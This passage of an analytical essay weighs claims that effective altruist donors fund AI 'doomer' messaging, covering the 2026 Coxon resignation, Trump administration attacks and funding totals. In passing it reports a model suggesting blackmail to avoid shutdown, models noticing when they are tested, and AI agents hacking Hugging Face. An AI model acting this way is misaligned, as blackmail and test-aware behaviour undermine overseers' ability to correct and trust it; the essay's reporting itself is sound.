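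The charge also covers far more people than effective altruism ever paid. Andreessen treats those who worry about hate speech and misinformation as another kind of "doomer". The links behind his sentence about paid critics lead to Stanford's AI institute, the Brookings Institution and a Washington Post opinion column, as well as to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied the risk of extinction. The Stanford link is at least a poor example of people being paid to panic. In his notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs writes that he followed it and found that researchers who already worked at Stanford had begun a project on AI and reported many benefits along with some causes for concern. Jacobs calls Andreessen's description of this "a plain old lie".

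Andreessen accepts that questioning motives isn't enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. He answers that AI is mathematics and code, so it can't want anything, and that predictions of doom can't be tested. Neither point concerns when AGI will arrive, so his case doesn't need it to be far away. He expects AI to accelerate very quickly if governments let it, and to become "the control layer for everything in the world." At times he sounds as if he expects AGI sooner than the people he is attacking.

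Andreessen's firm invests in the kind of start-up that he thinks regulation would shut out. The model has a name only for people who profit from a rule, but statements by people who profit from its absence also need to be "processed appropriately".

### Sacks and the polls

In August 2025 Sacks, by then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said on X that the "doomer" predictions had failed. They had assumed a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model improves itself, pulls away from its rivals and soon reaches superintelligence. Instead, he said, the leading models had converged on similar levels of performance. Of his complaints that year, this one bears most directly on timelines, and it doesn't depend on any claim about donors. It may also have been premature, because AI 2027, the best-known takeoff scenario, placed the takeoff two years after his post.

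In October he accused Anthropic of frightening people to achieve "regulatory capture", in which a company gets regulation that works to its own advantage. This put Anthropic in the role of Andreessen's bootlegger. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who in 2023 had opposed licensing because it looked like picking winners. Clark's position is some evidence against the accusation, since licensing is the rule that a would-be cartel should like best, but Anthropic could still want other rules.

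In the same week, Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, joined in. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reports that Kwon and Sacks separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics. Kwon's allegation counts against the view that AI companies and safety groups are running the same scheme, because a company that profits from alarm has little reason to discredit the people spreading it.

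In his November post, Sacks turned from the company to the philanthropists. According to Roytburg, he argued that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, and relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion to a small group of donors. As evidence that the money had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

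The comparison isn't enough to support that conclusion, because China and the United States also differ in their press, their politics and their recent experience of economic growth, any of which might affect how people feel about a new technology. To isolate the donors' effect, one would want to compare American opinion before and after the money arrived, or compare the United States with rich democracies where these donors spend little. The survey question was also about benefits and harms, not about when AGI will arrive. A respondent who thinks AGI is fifty years away can still dislike what AI is doing to schools, so even proof that the donors had caused the distrust wouldn't show how they had affected beliefs about timelines.

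Open Philanthropy didn't address the poll either. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that technology had drastically improved human well-being, and that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", a view that leaders across the political spectrum shared. The spokesperson was answering a complaint about gloom and didn't say whether the grants had changed anybody's mind.

Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruism to Roytburg, had a better objection. He said people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs to AI, and much less about extinction, which is the billionaires' fear. If he is right, the public's distrust of AI is different from the kind the donors funded. But he was giving his impression, and the polls only partly support it.

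Polls do show that distrust of AI is widespread among people who have little in common with the donors. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted guardrails on AI. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists that Nolan and Forlini cite, 70% were on the left. A campaign from their circle might be expected to persuade Democrats more than Republicans, but the Pew figures for the two parties are almost the same.

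Data centres are a further source of resentment. Fortune (2026), in an article on the resignation that set off the September dispute, reports that three trackers, Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026. The public had previously been split roughly evenly into three camps, but afterwards a majority opposed the centres. People who object to a nearby data centre are presumably worried about electricity bills and noise, and they don't need a view about AGI to object.

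By September 2026, the fear of extinction had spread well beyond effective altruism. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll followed two weeks of heavy publicity for one former employee's warning. Adelstein's distinction between the public's worries and the billionaires' had become harder to maintain.

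### A resignation two months early

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked there on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, after nearly three years at OpenAI. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes his charge that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Unlike most statements in this dispute, this one puts a date on the danger. AI that could kill everyone by 2030 would presumably have to be AGI, or close to it, before then.

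Colleagues backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon's thread had more than 115 million views within about a day.

He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their shares become theirs to keep, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably kept their stock.

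By then, a different account of Coxon's career was circulating. Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, wrote that he had spent six weeks at Anthropic. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that he had reportedly been there about six weeks, "or at most a few months". The six-week figure added to the suspicion that Coxon had joined in order to leave. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, thought the figure might come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile.

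Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and says they distract from real harms, but he defends Coxon. He says that people apparently on the right lied about Coxon's time at Anthropic and cast him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks someone who spent about three years at the two companies can probably testify to what many people there think, but that whether they are right is a separate question, partly outside Coxon's expertise.

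Coxon's loss of his shares supports that limited testimony. The accusation is that people exaggerate for gain, but he gave up pay to speak. Someone who only wanted to raise his employer's value would have kept the shares. Coxon's salary had also come from AI companies, so if money had shaped his beliefs, the influence would more likely have come from his employers than from the foundations Sacks had named.

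Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he had something to gain if alarm protects the established companies, though as a small shareholder he would be giving up a large, certain sum for a small, uncertain one. Fame can also lead to grants, speaking fees or a job. A planned operation could have waited two months and let him keep the stock he gave up, but his critics answer that the midterm elections would have been over by early November. His sacrifice is still some evidence that he is sincere, but it isn't conclusive, and his sincerity wouldn't show that 2030 is the right date.

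### Who shared the thread

The researcher Parker Thayer thought the thread was the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". According to Ough, Thayer looked at the first minutes after Coxon posted, when attention most affects how widely X's algorithm shows a post, and found "AI doomers" spreading the thread. Thayer said these people belonged to the same overlapping funding networks as the AI firms. He named Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and pointed out that Moskovitz and Tallinn, who finance them, had both invested in Anthropic. He also found it suspicious that the thread appeared so close to the release of what he called the most radical AI bill ever introduced.

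People in AI safety would probably have been among the first to share the thread whether or not anyone planned it. The first people to see a post are mostly the author's followers, and a researcher who worries about AI will have many followers who do too. If the chance that safety people dominate the sharing in the first minutes is 95% for a planned operation and 85% otherwise, someone who began with a 30% suspicion of a plan should raise it to about 32% on learning what Thayer found. Messages arranging the launch, or a draft passed round in advance, would be much stronger evidence. A payment to Coxon would be stronger still, but the connection Thayer draws is through the people who shared the thread.

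If the thread was planned, it was less spontaneous than it looked, but that wouldn't make anyone who shared it a liar. Campaigners time their announcements, and a person about to accuse two powerful companies has good reason to ask friends to be ready. Under Goldman's argument about independence, a plan would only mean that readers shouldn't count fifty allied accounts as fifty independent witnesses.

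Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who has spent decades trying to build AGI, alleges more coordination than Thayer does. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before he worked at either company, and that the group supported him with a well-practised media strategy. But he also concedes more than Thayer about motive, writing that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

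If Goertzel is right, Coxon's views came before his salary, which points to selection. But the popular story of a programmer frightened by what he is building would then be misleading too, because much of its force comes from the idea that something inside the company changed his mind. If he was already afraid when he arrived, his fear is weaker evidence about what is happening there. Coxon did make some observations that don't depend on his prior beliefs. He told Mills that models now know when researchers are testing them and think about it. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which he would be unlikely to volunteer if he wanted to frighten people as much as possible.

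Elon Musk replied to Thayer that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had long been in preparation, and that the thread was only "the match that lit the fire". Musk owns a frontier AI company and was an early backer of the Future of Life Institute. Later that month he joined Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in endorsing work on ways to pace the development of the most advanced models, so he evidently didn't think that a campaign to spread a worry showed the worry to be false.

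Thayer's argument has a deeper difficulty, because the donors who own part of Anthropic would be destroying their own investment if they were paying to regulate AI into oblivion. Regulation could enrich them only if Anthropic survived it. Critics whom Ough describes prefer this second version, in which worry leads to regulation, compliance becomes too expensive for newcomers, and the established companies then sell their shares to the public. Trump, meanwhile, asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, a fair question to which the accusers' best answer is "regulatory capture."

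Whether an executive's support for regulation serves the company depends on the regulation. A reporting duty that costs every developer $20 million a year would be a minor burden for Anthropic but would put a ten-person firm out of business, so Andreessen's bootlegger would favour it. Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence would most restrict the companies closest to building it. An executive who supports the reporting duty may be serving the company, while one who supports the ban is giving something up, but the accusation tends to treat them as the same.

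Tenbarge, a journalist not aligned with the investors, described the affair as a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Her suspicion is much like that of the AI ethics scholars, so for a few days that September both groups of accusers made nearly the same accusation against the same man.

### The Pentagon and the president

On 14 September Trump posted a series of messages about AI. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy, accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and listed it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles run by the *All-In* podcast. Trump told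 an audience of executives and investors over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

The week before, Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. The point about open-source AI is nearly the same as Andreessen's 2023 argument that established companies are losing ground to free rivals and want the government to step in.

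The Pentagon criticized the effective altruism movement itself, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" from one of its accounts. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian." Nolan and Forlini add that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military into submission.

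The campaign continued for the rest of the month. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. On 18 September Sacks wrote in *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* that the real plan was to place "unfireable EA minders" inside every AI company. He said they would complain to the press whenever they didn't get their way and win praise as whistleblowers, and he compared them to the teams that social media companies had set up to police posts. A week later *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

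The officials could point to a few facts. Scribner notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He also notes that Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. But the accusation had mostly shifted from the money to the ideology, and Michael's complaint did not depend on effective altruists having money.

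Nolan and Forlini say the administration attacked effective altruism partly because it feared falling behind China and worried that a slowdown could hurt a stock market that AI shares had lifted. They think the attacks also served to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation. They report that anti-AI feeling grew during the campaign, but Coxon's warning was still in the news, so it would be rash to attribute much of that growth to the officials.

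The dispute, like Andreessen's essay, was about the danger of AI. Trump denied that AI would take over, and he didn't say when AGI would arrive. An administration that praises AI as the key to American supremacy has no obvious interest in saying that powerful AI is a long way off.

### Ten thousand posts about the "doomers"

On 25 September, Tyler Johnston asked in the newsletter Model Republic whether the attacks on safety advocates were themselves an industry campaign (*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, 2026). He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and to identify dozens of accounts that had promoted the case against the advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a nonprofit that tests the abilities of advanced models), and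 arguing that existing liability law could take the place of regulation.

All nine had been around for some time, and each jumped immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* also contributed and probably explains the sudden interest in METR.

Much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political operatives working for them. Johnston lists Andreessen's firm, a16z, and the *All-In* podcast, along with the advocacy groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. a16z, which published the 2023 essay, also funds some of the groups repeating its themes three years later.

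Other active accounts had no known ties to the industry. Johnston names Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and a few commentators on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He lists some other accounts as having uncertain links. These accounts weaken the idea of a single campaign.

Because Johnston first looked for accounts that were pushing the narrative and then examined who they belonged to, the study describes the loudest critics and provides little evidence about critics in general. The keywords also affect which posts turn up, and an AI model that sorts thousands of jokes, insults and arguments into nine categories will misclassify some. A jump after 8 September is weak evidence of coordination, because anyone with an opinion about AI safety had a reason to post that week.

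The study most needs a comparison. Applying the same method to the accounts that praised Coxon would probably reveal dozens of people linked to a few organisations, all posting more after the same event. Thayer found very nearly that. Johnston partly concedes the point, granting that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and saying the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets."

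Johnston isn't neutral, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as misconduct by AI companies. Model Republic's website links to the group. It is unclear who funds the group, and its donors may overlap with the ones Sacks complains about. Johnston's article warrants as much skepticism as Thayer's thread. Each has documented that his opponents have allies, but neither has shown that those allies are insincere.

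In November, Model Republic reported a different kind of evidence, payment for particular posts. Its article *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, concludes that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid, over more than a year, to promote articles friendly to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended selling chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". The marketing company Urban Legend appears to have organised the campaigns. Most of the posts did not disclose that they were advertisements. One did, and it named Build American AI, a group connected to Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

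That finding is only probable, because Dowdell inferred most of the payments from the pattern of posts. If he is right, the sponsors picked the article and the influencers endorsed it.

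## The funding totals, from half a billion to nearly three billion dollars

The "more than $1 billion" that Sacks cited against the safety movement began as half that amount. In December 2023 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, published *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* on the technology blog Techdirt. She wrote that effective altruist organisations had given half a billion dollars to work on "AI Existential Risk" since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The other main sources were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (which made small grants) and the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

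Weiss-Blatt took her numbers from the funders' websites and from public collections of grant records, so sceptics can check them. She left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation, so her total covers only the kind of safety work the critics have in mind. From the AI ethics side, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, which is compatible with her total.

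Half a billion dollars over ten years is about $50 million a year. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, once a fan of effective altruism, complained that the money could have saved 100,000 lives if it had gone to fighting malaria, or one life for every $5,000. His complaint is about waste, so it doesn't depend on whether the money changed anyone's opinion.

### One gift of $665 million

Weiss-Blatt later revised the total upwards to "over $1 Billion". In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she pointed out that two summaries of the public data, with totals of $500 million and $883 million, had both omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including that money brings the totals to about $1.17 billion and $1.55 billion.

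The $665 million was cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute in 2021. It accounts for 57% of the lower total and 43% of the higher one. Her 2023 article said nearly 90% of the institute's funds came from Elon Musk, which can't be right for any period that includes Buterin's gift.

Adding the $665 million gift to the original half billion mixes money that one organisation had received and could keep for decades with money that funders had granted to other organisations. In 2025 the institute made eight grants worth $7.08 million. At that rate it would need about 94 years to give away $665 million, although it also spends money on its own staff and campaigns. A gift of cryptocurrency may also sell for well below its value on the day it arrives.

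By November 2025 this distinction had disappeared. Fortune (2025), citing Weiss-Blatt, reported that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried had "poured" more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce the risk. By her own figures, more than half of the lower total was a gift that the institute may still have held.

### What Coefficient says it gives

Coefficient's yearly figures show the flow of money more clearly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing more people into the field). In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

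Adding the 2024 and 2025 figures to Weiss-Blatt's original half billion brings the total to about $1.02 billion by the end of 2025, not counting what other funders gave in those two years. Sacks's figure of "more than $1 billion" was therefore about right for grants, although Weiss-Blatt had reached it by adding an endowment.

A single funding commitment can cover several years of spending. Coefficient's renewal for Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, is worth $68 million over three years, or just under $23 million a year. Counting the full amount in 2026 would overstate spending for that year and understate it for the next two.

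Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by a platform for public grant-making, puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $409 million. The total combines two funds in Coefficient's public database: $324.3 million for work on transformative AI and $85 million for opportunities in global catastrophic risk, some of which may have gone to work outside AI. But the database is incomplete and doesn't yet show a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026, its largest ever for AI safety. A range of $350 million to $410 million for 2025 seems safer than either figure alone.

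The growth matters for the accusation because most of the money is recent. Coefficient's commitments rose about sixfold in two years, so grants made in 2026 can't have prompted the warnings of 2023, although the hope of such grants may have. Coefficient gives its own shortened timelines as one reason for the increase. If so, at least for the donor, the belief came before the additional funding.

### The map of October 2026

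Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map brings the total to $2.879 billion, from five sources. The two new ones are Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare, and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy.

| Source of money | On the map | Figures to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2.034 billion | $519 million committed in 2024 and 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
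| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million | $7.08 million in grants in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million | The fund's own running total, including $64 million for 2026 |
| Macroscopic | $112.4 million | $30 million in 2025; up to $100 million planned for all its causes in 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | $10 million in 2025; an estimated $20 million in 2026 |

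The figure for Coefficient makes sense only if it includes the expected commitments for 2026. If the count stopped at the end of 2025, Coefficient would have had to give about $1.5 billion before 2024, three times what Weiss-Blatt had found for all the effective altruist funders. Including $1 billion for 2026 leaves about $515 million for the years before 2024, close to her earlier count.

The Schmidt figure equals the $10 million given in 2025 plus an estimate for 2026. The estimate also appears in the summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, with a note that Schmidt Sciences hadn't published the total for its 2026 calls. Macroscopic's $112.4 million is hard to reach without counting most of its plan for 2026, which isn't confined to AI.

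The Future of Life Institute's $486.2 million is less than the single gift that Weiss-Blatt had previously included in her total, but far more than the institute passes on to outsiders. The network presumably holds much of this money, spends it on its own work or moves it between its own organisations. A transfer from an institute to its affiliate adds nothing to the field's funds, so counting it again as a grant overstates how much the field has.

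Excluding the institute's network and all the 2026 money leaves a rough estimate of $1.2 billion in grants by the end of 2025. Adding the main funders' later giving to the half billion of 2023 gives about the same figure. Coefficient had committed a good part of the 2026 money by October, but some of it was still only planned.

Funding plans also change quickly. In the summer Manifund expected Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, to move $350 million in 2026, but by November it expected $200 million. Over the same months Manifund's estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $30 million to $64 million. Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor to that fund in 2026 and is paying for $29 million of its main round, so a total that includes both the fund and Moskovitz's giving could count that sum twice.

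The map also leaves money out, because its five sources don't include Longview or the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, though by November the foundation had published no list of the grants. An accuser interested in donors from effective altruism has good reason to omit the foundation, but that means the map doesn't show total AI safety philanthropy.

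Manifund's database, Trace, records about $2.8 billion of AI safety funding going back to 2003. This agrees with Weiss-Blatt's figure, but both probably rely on many of the same public records, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Manifund warns that AI did most of the sorting of grants by cause and may have made mistakes. For funders that don't report their donations, Manifund enters its best guesses, an approach it says follows an essay in praise of "Made-Up Statistics". It lists one such fund at an estimated $47 million, of which it can itemise only 9%.

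### The $43 billion machine

The largest figures come from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project. It describes a network of effective altruist donors and Anthropic's co-founders, board members, investors and employees. It says this network has deployed $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion, and has made more than $611 million in political donations.

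The $5.9 billion can't all be AI safety money. It is more than twice the total on Weiss-Blatt's map, which is itself generous, so at least $3 billion must have gone to something else, most likely Coefficient's other causes. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and AI safety received perhaps 35% to 40% of that. In July 2026 it raised its yearly allocation to the charities that GiveWell recommends, mostly in global health, to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety. Donors who fund malaria nets may have political views, but that money doesn't pay anyone to predict AGI.

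In its press release, the Bull Moose Project goes further than in the summary, saying that the groups spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". By the report's own figures, political giving comes to about a tenth of that. The group also rounds $37.8 billion up to $40 billion and says Anthropic's founders have pledged it to manipulate American opinion. But a pledge to give away a fortune doesn't commit the giver to funding AI safety, let alone persuasion, and its value could fall with the company's share price before anyone spends the money.

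The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* harshly criticises both the report and the New York Post story that publicised it. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. According to Pixel Envy, most of the report concerns the political spending of Anthropic and people connected with it. That spending may merit a report, but the $43 billion figure is a poor measure of the size of AI safety philanthropy.

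### What the money buys

The big grants mostly go to research. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, and at least $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood was one of two key organisations OpenAI turned to after AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into safety work.

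Coefficient chose these examples for its own announcement, so they may not be typical. But Campos and Schiff also found the sector's philanthropy unusually focused on technical problems rather than social ones. An outsider can check much of this technical work without knowing when its authors expect AGI.

Training is a second large use of the funding. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety, received $25.6 million from Coefficient for three years of general support. BlueDot now makes grants too. By November 2026 it had made 1,276, averaging about $7,200. A critic might reasonably worry more about these small grants than about Resolution's $160 million, because a person who has just left a job to enter the field depends heavily on the field's goodwill. Coefficient has also transferred its career-change programme to BlueDot, with a grant to support it, so the same money can appear in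 the records twice, first as a grant to BlueDot and later as a grant from it.

Both main donors fund policy work. Coefficient paid for most of the Washington network that Politico described. Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws, off-switches, speed limits on AI development and certification of data centres. Someone who wants an off-switch probably thinks it could be needed soon, but the proposal doesn't depend on predicting when AGI will arrive.

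Reliable percentages for these uses are hard to calculate. MATS, another training programme, commissioned a count of the field's organisations, staff and budgets in the spring of 2026, and the results should help. Some groups will still be hard to classify. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for example, administers grants for Coefficient and handles expenses for 26 research groups, some of whose work has nothing to do with AI. Many researchers also advise governments or appear in the press, so a grant that looks like pure research may pay for some advocacy.

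Public messaging appears to receive a small part of the money. The Future of Life Institute's grants for 2025 include $1 million to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. In an article collected on *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, Weiss-Blatt objects that a documentary about AI presents Tristan Harris as standing between the camps, although his Center for Humane Technology received $500,000 from the institute. The grant funded policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Funding consistent messaging is closer to what the accusation describes than anything in the research grants.

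### Reporters with outside salaries

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the center had seven fellows in 2024 and sixteen in 2025, at outlets including Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and NBC News. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

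Under Tarbell's rules, neither the centre nor its donors have editorial control over what fellows write. The centre says it selects applicants for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." Its director, Cillian Crosson, told the Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. When the fellow at NBC wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed that the institute helps fund Tarbell.

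The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples include chatbots that could encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models, leaks of sensitive data and the energy use of data centres. Most of these are present harms, and AI ethics scholars accuse the same donors of crowding out attention to them. The examples also include models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, but none concerns when AGI might arrive. The review also did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may write about much the same things.

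The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes the hostile case that funding can shape coverage even without editorial interference: "He who pays for the beat will, given enough time, shape the beat." The argument has some merit, since NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, and a newsroom short of money will cover more of whatever subject comes with a free reporter. The selection of fellows could also affect coverage, because somebody has to judge what counts as an "understanding of AI", and a panel that expects AGI soon might see a sceptic as poorly informed. NBC's disclosure shows that The Dossier goes too far when it says readers have no way of knowing about the funding.

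### Sponsored videos

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays YouTube creators to make or host videos about the danger of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

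Here a sponsor pays for a particular video on a subject it has chosen, so the comparison with drug companies fits better than it does for a fellowship. One video was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, defends the method by pointing to a "massive awareness gap" among the public and saying that people get much of their information from creators. Hank Green, who made the paid post for SciShow, says he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views. He leans toward the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", so the sponsorship did not convert him, but it gave ControlAI the audience it needed.

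Other programmes fund coverage of the subject more than a particular conclusion about it. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output during those weeks to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean either job losses or extinction. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a media programme on which it plans to spend $100,000 a month. By September 2026 the institute was prioritising content about the replacement of workers, growing harms from advanced systems and loss of control. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's administrators, by contrast, say they don't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

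Viewers can reward exaggeration without help from donors. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

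### Which total to use, and for what

The funding claim is true. Manifund's figures for 2025 total about $566 million, 72% of it from Coefficient. Expected funding for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, with Coefficient's share falling to 54% as other large funders arrive. These totals count some money twice because funders give to each other, but after any plausible correction the field would still rely on large funders rather than many small donors.

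| Question | Most defensible figure |
|---|---|
| How much had effective altruist funders given by the time of the 2023 warnings? | About $500 million since 2014 |
| How much had the main funders granted by the end of 2025? | Roughly $1.2 billion |
| How much does the field receive in a year? | About $570 million in 2025; perhaps $1.85 billion in 2026 |
| How much have donors granted, set aside or planned in all? | About $2.9 billion, leaving out some large funders |

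Very little of this money pays directly for statements about when AGI will arrive. The clearest case is the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* records about $2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, including $500,000 in matching money. Epoch AI's renewal adds nearly $23 million a year, though much of that pays for benchmarks and data that could show slow progress as easily as fast progress. The Future of Life Institute's media programme would add $1.2 million a year if all its videos were about timelines, which they aren't. Together these come to about $26 million a year, or 1.4% of what Manifund expects for 2026. Even doubled to allow for Tarbell, ControlAI and forecasters missing from this list, the total would be below 3%.

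That percentage may understate the money's influence for two reasons. Researchers funded for other work still talk about timelines, and if their income depends on donors who take early dates seriously, the incentive could affect nearly the whole field. Forecasts are also cheap to fund. The grant to the AI Futures Project was about one-eightieth the size of the grant to Resolution, yet it supported the people who wrote AI 2027.

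## Whether funders reward short timelines: a 2019 essay, two prize contests and funded research

Very little safety money pays directly for forecasts, but donors could still influence what people say about AGI if those who expect it soon got grants for other work more easily. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a similar accusation in 2019, four years before Andreessen's essay, when she called short AI timelines a scam.

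### An insider's accusation

Taylor argued that anyone who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and that an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is possible soon, so people who say it is raise more money. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union and didn't produce the simulation.

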